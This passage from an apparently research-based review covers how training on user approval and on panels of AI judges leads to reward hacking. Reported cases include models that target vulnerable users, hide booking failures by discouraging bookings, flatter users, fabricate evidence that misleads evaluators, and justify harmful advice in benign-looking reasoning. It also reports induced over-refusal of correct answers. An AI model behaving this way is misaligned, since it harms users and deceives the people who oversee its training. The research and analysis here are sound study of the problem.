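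In these follow-up tests, half of the users were susceptible. At that share, an exploit may earn more approval overall even without targeting, so training discourages it less in a model that can't tell users apart. Williams and colleagues say that the 75% and 20% figures would probably change with the share of susceptible users. In the conference version of their paper, they also say that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify. The result at 2% came from descriptions that made the difference between users fairly obvious, and nobody has shown that a model would learn to target such rare users from faint clues.

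### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data, which teach a model to prefer harmless replies. This did not help much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. The checks often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

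The checker failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, so the model learned to discourage users from booking. For example, one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. The checker missed much of this behaviour, although the researchers had told it that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

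Standard benchmarks missed most of the damage. Two of them measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in answers to quiz questions and in feedback on people's work. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence with something toxic. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
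| Therapy setting, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy setting, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy setting, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

On benchmark questions, the model that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original, and the model with added safety data looked better, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy chats. The questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

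Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write down its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It rarely described openly that it was exploiting a user's weakness.

### Evidence from real users

Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They did not test real people because doing so would have been very costly and might have been unethical. However, they note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. This evidence is only suggestive, because those platforms also offered companionship and may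 have attracted more vulnerable people.

Companies have since published results from training on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They built a reward model that predicts hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested two versions against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each:

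| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as average. The most strongly trained version of the model therefore began saying goodbye for no reason. In one conversation it did so repeatedly while the user typed gibberish.

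Hearts are so rare that users who dislike a reply can hardly penalize it by withholding one. Suppose a new style makes 12% of users give hearts ten times as often and annoys the other 88% so much that they stop giving them. Hearts would still rise by 20%. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A small group of enthusiastic users could explain this, but so could a slight increase among all users. The researchers report results by type of conversation, which doesn't separate these explanations.

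In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. This and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

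Like the simulated experiment, this case shows that ordinary tests can miss the effects of training on user approval, but it is weaker evidence that such training targets particular users. The company found that stored memories of users made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The change was also easy to notice and drew far more complaints than flattery aimed at one user in fifty would have, which may be why it lasted only a few days.

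Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward for Meta's AI characters. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model could therefore predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. The team used the predictions only to help choose among candidate replies for the training data.

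A few users can also steer a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from people with no special access made a model spread false information to other users. This resembles the case where any share of susceptible raters is enough, because users who never see the false claim during training can't vote against it.

Researchers have begun to measure manipulation with real participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) records changes in people's beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. To test whether a model targets people who are easy to influence, a study would also have to train the model on participants' approval and compare how it treats those people with how it treats people who are hard to influence. Nobody appears to have done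 this, or to have repeated the 2% experiment with a current model.

Companies that train on user feedback could look for targeting in their own data. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, since general test questions may lack the clues that trigger the behaviour. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because they don't have the conversations.

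## Errors that all raters share survive averaging

Adding raters weakens an exploit that fools only some of them, but not one that fools them all. Most groups of raters fall between these cases because their errors partly overlap, and the more they overlap, the less averaging helps.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose J raters score the same set of responses. Across these responses, each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have an average correlation of ρ. The averaged error then has variance

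σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

The formula adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, then divides by J². As J grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second rises towards ρ. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/J, so the group is worth as much as

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent raters. This is the effective number of votes. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in 1965 for surveys, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. At a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five.

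If the raters' individual tastes and slips are unrelated, ρ is the fraction of each rater's error variance that comes from the shared error, c. Only differences in c between responses matter, so a shared error that added one point to every response's score would have no variance and do no harm.

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 proves that a large group can be more reliable than one person. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of nine and over 99.99% of the time in a group of 101.

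Now suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward, and each judge gets these right 85% of the time. The other 20% contain a trap that only one judge in ten notices. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right only 79.6% of the time, and no larger group could do better than 80%. The judges' errors have a correlation of 0.43, so nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. On the trap questions, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Training can make this worse if the policy learns to write such traps more often.

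### Panels of AI judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap for nine AI models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

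The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes equally often but independently, their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%.

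The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, using how much the hundred people disagreed as the measure of difficulty. These differences accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall. But every model may still misjudge sentences that people find easy, so human disagreement may not reflect all the difficulty that the judges shared.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
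|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs from another source | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible hypothesis | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The last task is the closest to training on preferences. In practice, a developer would need trusted answers to know which judge was best.

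Rewording the instructions hardly changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Two standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any task. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

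Kohli also estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people, about twice as many as for the judges. For each pair, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred available, without tracking individual people, and compared them with the majority of the same hundred. This method treats an error that most people make as the truth, and it hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The judges were marked wrong whenever they disagreed with the human majority, even if they were right. The figures therefore don't show that people share fewer errors than AI models do.

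Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the judges' errors correlated at 0.21, which makes their ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones. Counting all ten as separate evidence made results look too certain. In up to 28% of random samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted them this way found a significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted only once.

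More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Faulty reference labels may explain part of this, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answered correctly is counted as wrong. If several judges each erred independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the reference labels were wrong, the judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of pairs.

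A higher number of effective votes does not always mean better decisions. Adding five of the weaker judges to a panel of six capable ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, because those models rarely made errors.

The effective number of votes can rise while decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels of some pairs so that a group of judges with a strong bias towards the first or second position failed together. With 20% of the labels altered, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% when 5% of the labels were altered. The average correlation over all pairs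 of judges can fall when one group fails together and the others don't, even if that group is large enough to swing the vote.

### Why disagreement doesn't reveal shared error

A developer might treat disagreement between judges as a warning that their average is unreliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. In the simplest case, each judge's error is the shared error c plus an error u of the judge's own. For J judges,

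variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response around their mean. The shared error cancels out of the disagreement because it moves every judge's score by the same amount. For three invented panels of nine judges:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the averaged error |
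|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, independent judges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Noisy, independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Judges with a large shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Raters disagree equally within the first and third panels, but the third panel's average has 82 times the error variance of the first's. Raters disagree most within the second panel, yet its average is far more reliable than the third's.

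No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish a shared error from real quality. In the tax example, Ana, Ben and Chloe gave the confident answer 9, 6 and 9. These scores fit an answer of quality 8 with no shared error just as well as an answer of quality 4 that all three overrate, by four points on average. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Without an outside standard, a developer can therefore find the shared error only by assuming something about how the errors arise.

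The outside standard may also be wrong. If it has random errors with variance τ², they appear in every judge's measured error and make the variance of the shared error look larger by τ². Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors would solve this, because the covariance between a judge's errors against one and against the other leaves out the noise in both. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy standard gave estimates of up to 1.63, while two standards gave 0.62.

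This was much harder with real models. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as standards. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. A standard was most needed on the open-ended prompts, since a computer could check the answers to the maths problems, but neither model could be trusted to provide one there.

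### How choosing the best response magnifies error

As with a single reward model, picking the highest score from many responses favours overrated ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the policy writes K responses and the panel's average score picks one, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v log K)

on average. Here log is the natural logarithm and v is the variance of the averaged error, provided that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The chance that a given response's error exceeds t is then at most exp(−t²/2v). Among K responses, the chance that any error exceeds t is at most K times as large, and this stays small only if t is above about √(2v log K).

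The first three columns below apply this to 1,000 responses, with judges whose errors have variance 1. The last two go beyond the theorem by assuming that quality and error are unrelated and normally distributed, and that quality has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Panel | v | Limit on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
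| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Perfect scoring would pick a response with a quality of about 3.2. Nine judges with Kohli's level of correlation do better than one judge, but much worse than nine independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation, however many, would lower the limit only from 2.5 to 2.3.

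The example is optimistic, because with normal errors the expected quality of the winner never falls as K grows. Overoptimization needs errors that can grow faster than quality as K rises, like those of the reward model that gave every answer with a proverb a 10. A rare exploit that all the judges greatly overrate would break the assumption about extreme errors, or would require a much larger v. The limit is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to picking from a fixed set, because the policy keeps moving towards responses that scored well. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to responses chosen based on earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay equally well behaved at every step. They say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the panel.

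In 120 simulated settings that met the assumptions, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models from three families, using a sixth as the standard. Four of them together were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. When they picked the best of 32 responses, averaging four reward models instead of using one cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The chosen response's shortfall in quality compared with the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

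A test on 120 maths problems with known answers gave a similar result. Choosing answers with five reward models instead of one raised the share of right answers by 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, was reliably better than the plain average. The language model got only 3% of its answers right, so there were few right answers to choose from.

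Afrin and Shihab tried twice to turn the theory into practical tools, and both attempts failed. They first computed a guarantee for the maths task from measured errors. In all 855 settings it was too loose to exclude any possible result, because they had 80 pairs of responses and needed about 100,000. They then trained a policy on the prompts where the judges disagreed most. Over three runs, an outside judge scored it only 0.023 higher than a policy trained on random prompts, a difference that could easily be chance.

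### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Averaging reward models during training can delay overoptimization without preventing it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained a language model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

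The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five. In one test, they used best-of-n sampling to summarize Reddit posts and judged the results with a larger reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining and 90% with five whose pretraining differed. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often with single reward models and least often with groups whose pretraining differed.

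The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. Scores from a separate language model not trained on that data showed more cases in which quality fell as training moved the policy further from its starting point.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that averaging did not prevent:

| Task | What training against the group did |
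|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | Raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Doubled their length |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Doubled the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Made them shorter |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Made them leave out numbers |

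The exploits had different origins. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training turned this into a strong preference. But lists were about equally common in the answers raters preferred and those they rejected, so the labels gave little reason to favour lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way to responses unlike those in their training data. The models had all learned from the same comparisons, so averaging could remove errors caused by chance during training, but not errors caused by gaps or mistakes in the labels.

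During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, but they still agreed on these exploits. A developer who watched only for disagreement would have missed the exploits.

### Training against a panel of judges

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a panel of AI judges did not stop exploitation either. They trained a small language model on school maths problems. The reward for each answer was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would say it was correct. At first, the model acted as its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as when they used the true answers.

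As training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and repeated the final answer or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts tried to make the judge harder to fool by averaging the rewards from four judges (the policy itself and three models from other developers). The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Most of the judges accepted the same empty arguments.

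Because the reward averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, one low probability can reduce it sharply. If three judges say yes with probability 99% and the fourth with probability 1%, the reward is the same as from one judge who says yes 31% of the time, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves would give 74.5%. The exploits succeeded even though a single judge with a very low probability of saying yes could have cut the reward heavily.

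Giving a single judge a few correct answers helped more than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it was given 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithm may also explain why so few were enough. As an invented example, suppose an exploit raises the judge's probability of saying yes from 95% to 99%, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong, the probability falls to 0.01%, which lowers the reward by 9.2. Even if this happens on only 1% of problems, the expected loss of 0.09 is more than the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, the same exploit would still raise the expected reward.

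Shared errors can also make judges reject good answers. Yue and Vance trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", and found that judges were unusually doubtful about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. They tested a jury that accepted an answer if at least three of its five judges did. They made the judges strict enough that the jury accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

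The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it shared their tendency to reject correct answers about former capitals. The 750 training questions included twelve about former capitals that the model answered correctly, and the jury rejected ten or eleven of these answers, depending on the model. After training, one model refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had named correctly before, and the other refused to name 95%. Training with single judges of the same strictness led to refusal rates of 53 to 82% for the first model and 89 to 98% for the second.

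Strictness alone explains some of this. When Yue and Vance rejected correct answers at random, so that the models said "I don't know" equally often overall, the two models refused 19% and 50% of the former capitals. The rest came mainly from the judges' verdicts on the twelve training answers. In a separate test without a live judge, the researchers set those verdicts by hand and changed nothing else. Rejecting all twelve instead of none raised the second model's refusals from 31% to 97%.

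When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with single strict judges still named the right capital in at least 90% of the cases they had refused. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, because the judges had mostly changed which questions the models refused rather than how many.

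## What human raters reward in common

AI judges are trained on much the same text, which may be why they make so many of the same mistakes. People vary more in education, taste and mood, so a large group of human raters might share fewer errors. Testing this would require measuring how many raters share each weakness.

Suppose a confident tone raises approval by ten percentage points on average. It might raise every rater's approval by ten points, or raise it by 50 points for one rater in five and not at all for the rest. Training rewards the tone equally in both cases. A developer could correct the second case by excluding the susceptible raters or letting the others outvote them, but choosing different raters from the same population would not correct the first. Most studies report only the average, which doesn't show which case applies.

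### Wrong answers that convinced new evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tricks a model learns from pooled judgments also work on people outside the pool. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

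The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two chatbots. The other was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, human evaluators had also relied on a few simple tests.

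The researchers then recruited new evaluators, who judged responses from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses accepted | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
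|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three experiments. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it made up statistics about academic publishing, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

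The last column shows that a few gullible evaluators did not cause the result, but not that the evaluators who showed no rise resisted being misled. If each answer received one verdict, each of the 35 evaluators judged only about seven answers from each model per test. With so few answers, about a third of the evaluators would show no rise by chance even if training had misled everybody equally.

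The evaluators were also all short of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can usually find the right answer if they have long enough.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed for 86 to 88% of the questions, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a chance to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw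 no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation. Another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real raters can't check long texts either. The critics also say there that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect on the programming task.

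The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers, but it weakens the finding about people less. The new evaluators had the passage, which the reward models did not, and they still accepted far more wrong answers from the model after its training.

### Agreement with the user

Raters with opposite opinions can share a preference for answers that agree with them. If users reveal their politics, a model can agree with a socialist in one conversation and a conservative in the next, and both may prefer it to a model that argues. Averaging their ratings does not cancel this preference, because the same tactic works on both.

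In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which features of a response raters reward, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by no more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

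Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a persuasive defence of the misconception and an explanation of why it was wrong, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were judging someone else's belief, so the test measured whether a false argument convinced them, not whether they enjoyed being told they were right. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining judgments from more people, but this would help only with misconceptions where most people prefer the truth.

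*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. This table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user. The last column covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships.

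| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

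Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. With a weak KL penalty, training on even a 59% preference can make the model give the preferred kind of response almost every time, as happened with the 60% vote in the earlier example.

However, much of this agreement was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and teach it to models. They add that a reward model could still learn to reward agreement when the user's claim is valid, and then also reward it when the claim is invalid.

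The last column is the best evidence that raters do not all share this weakness. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The two groups also had different instructions and saw different conversations, so the contrast may not be due to the raters themselves. The comparison also does not show how much individuals differ within each dataset.

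Sycophancy in a model does not prove that raters rewarded it. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models just by putting a matching user profile before the question.

People also dislike some kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. Participants viewed excited chatbots more favourably and obsequious ones less favourably. Training on their approval would therefore tend to remove obsequiousness and keep excitement.

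### Length and formatting

Voters on public comparison sites often prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes that were not ties. When the researchers estimated the effects of length and formatting together, lists and bold text mattered more than length, and headings had no effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning after the researchers controlled for other features.

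Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer these features. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and bold text can make that information easier to find. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that an earlier attempt to correct Chatbot Arena's rankings for style could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Training can still take a reasonable preference too far, as when it doubled the length of the summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

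Vote totals also give little information about individual voters. The longer answer would win 72% of the time if every voter picked it at that rate, or if 44% of voters always picked it and the rest chose at random. A small group with the opposite taste would hardly change the total, nor would any group as small as the 2% that Williams and colleagues' model learned to target.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers and gave reasons for their choices. Just 21 kinds of preference covered more than 90% of the reasons. People therefore seem to use similar criteria, but they may apply them in opposite directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters disagreed, and the likely cause was most often length, because some people want detail and others want a short answer.

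The preference for length can also disappear. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, the longer reply won only 51.05% of comparisons. The replies were short, and raters had to follow detailed criteria and justify every choice. The researchers attribute the result to all three conditions but did not vary them separately.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 is the largest known case of a model that learned to please from the pooled feedback of many users. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considers user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

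The pre-release user trial compared totals, such as thumbs-up ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. Its good results therefore suggest only that the model appealed to the average user in the test. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and some of its expert testers worried more about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI did not publish how many users were in the test or how strongly they preferred the new model, so we cannot tell from this case whether most users liked it a little or some liked it a great deal. The later complaints may have come from other users, or from users who enjoyed the flattery briefly and then tired of it.

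OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more weight on differences between users. The company wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". But if many users like being agreed with, offering more personalities would not remove the incentive to flatter them.

### Pictures that fool networks and people

Experiments with pictures give clearer counts of how many individuals an attack affects. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures so that an ensemble of ten image classifiers would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. They used no human judgments to design the attack. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between the two animals. As a control, they added the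 same alteration upside down, which hardly affected the classifiers.

| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on the original picture | Less accurate than on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the alterations had no effect, only about half of the people in each row should have done worse. About two thirds did worse in the comparison with the control, which is the fairer one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size, in which the attack raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points more than the control did.

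Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three larger experiments, each with about 390 people and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture and chose, for instance, the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. On average, they chose the same copy as the networks about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. With changes of at most two colour steps out of 256, people's choices in one experiment matched the attack's target 52% of the time. The choices of a network not used to create the alterations matched it 85.3% of the time.

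The average shift in that experiment was small, only 0.18 of the standard deviation between participants. If their results followed a normal distribution, about 57% would lean the way the attack pushed them and 43% would not, though some of this spread comes from the limited number of choices each person made. The researchers could barely have seen the effect in one participant, but it was clear in the average of nearly 400. Pooling raters can likewise give training a reliable signal from a weakness too slight to notice in any one of them. Some pictures also worked on separate groups of participants, so the effect did not depend on who took part.

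Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found less in common. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they report that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between participants and between images. Agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Some participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

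More time also helps people resist the alterations, but perhaps not completely. When neither answer was right, Elsayed and colleagues' alterations influenced quick answers but had no significant effect on slow ones. Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the attack still raised their error rate to 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. The researchers used large alterations in this test and suspect that some simply hid useful parts of the picture.

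### Skilled raters and missing measurements

None of these studies properly tests whether skill protects raters. Wen and colleagues had already removed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the questions, mainly for low accuracy or for blindly agreeing with the model, and half of the 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. Training therefore misled people who were probably more careful than ordinary crowdworkers, but the researchers did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

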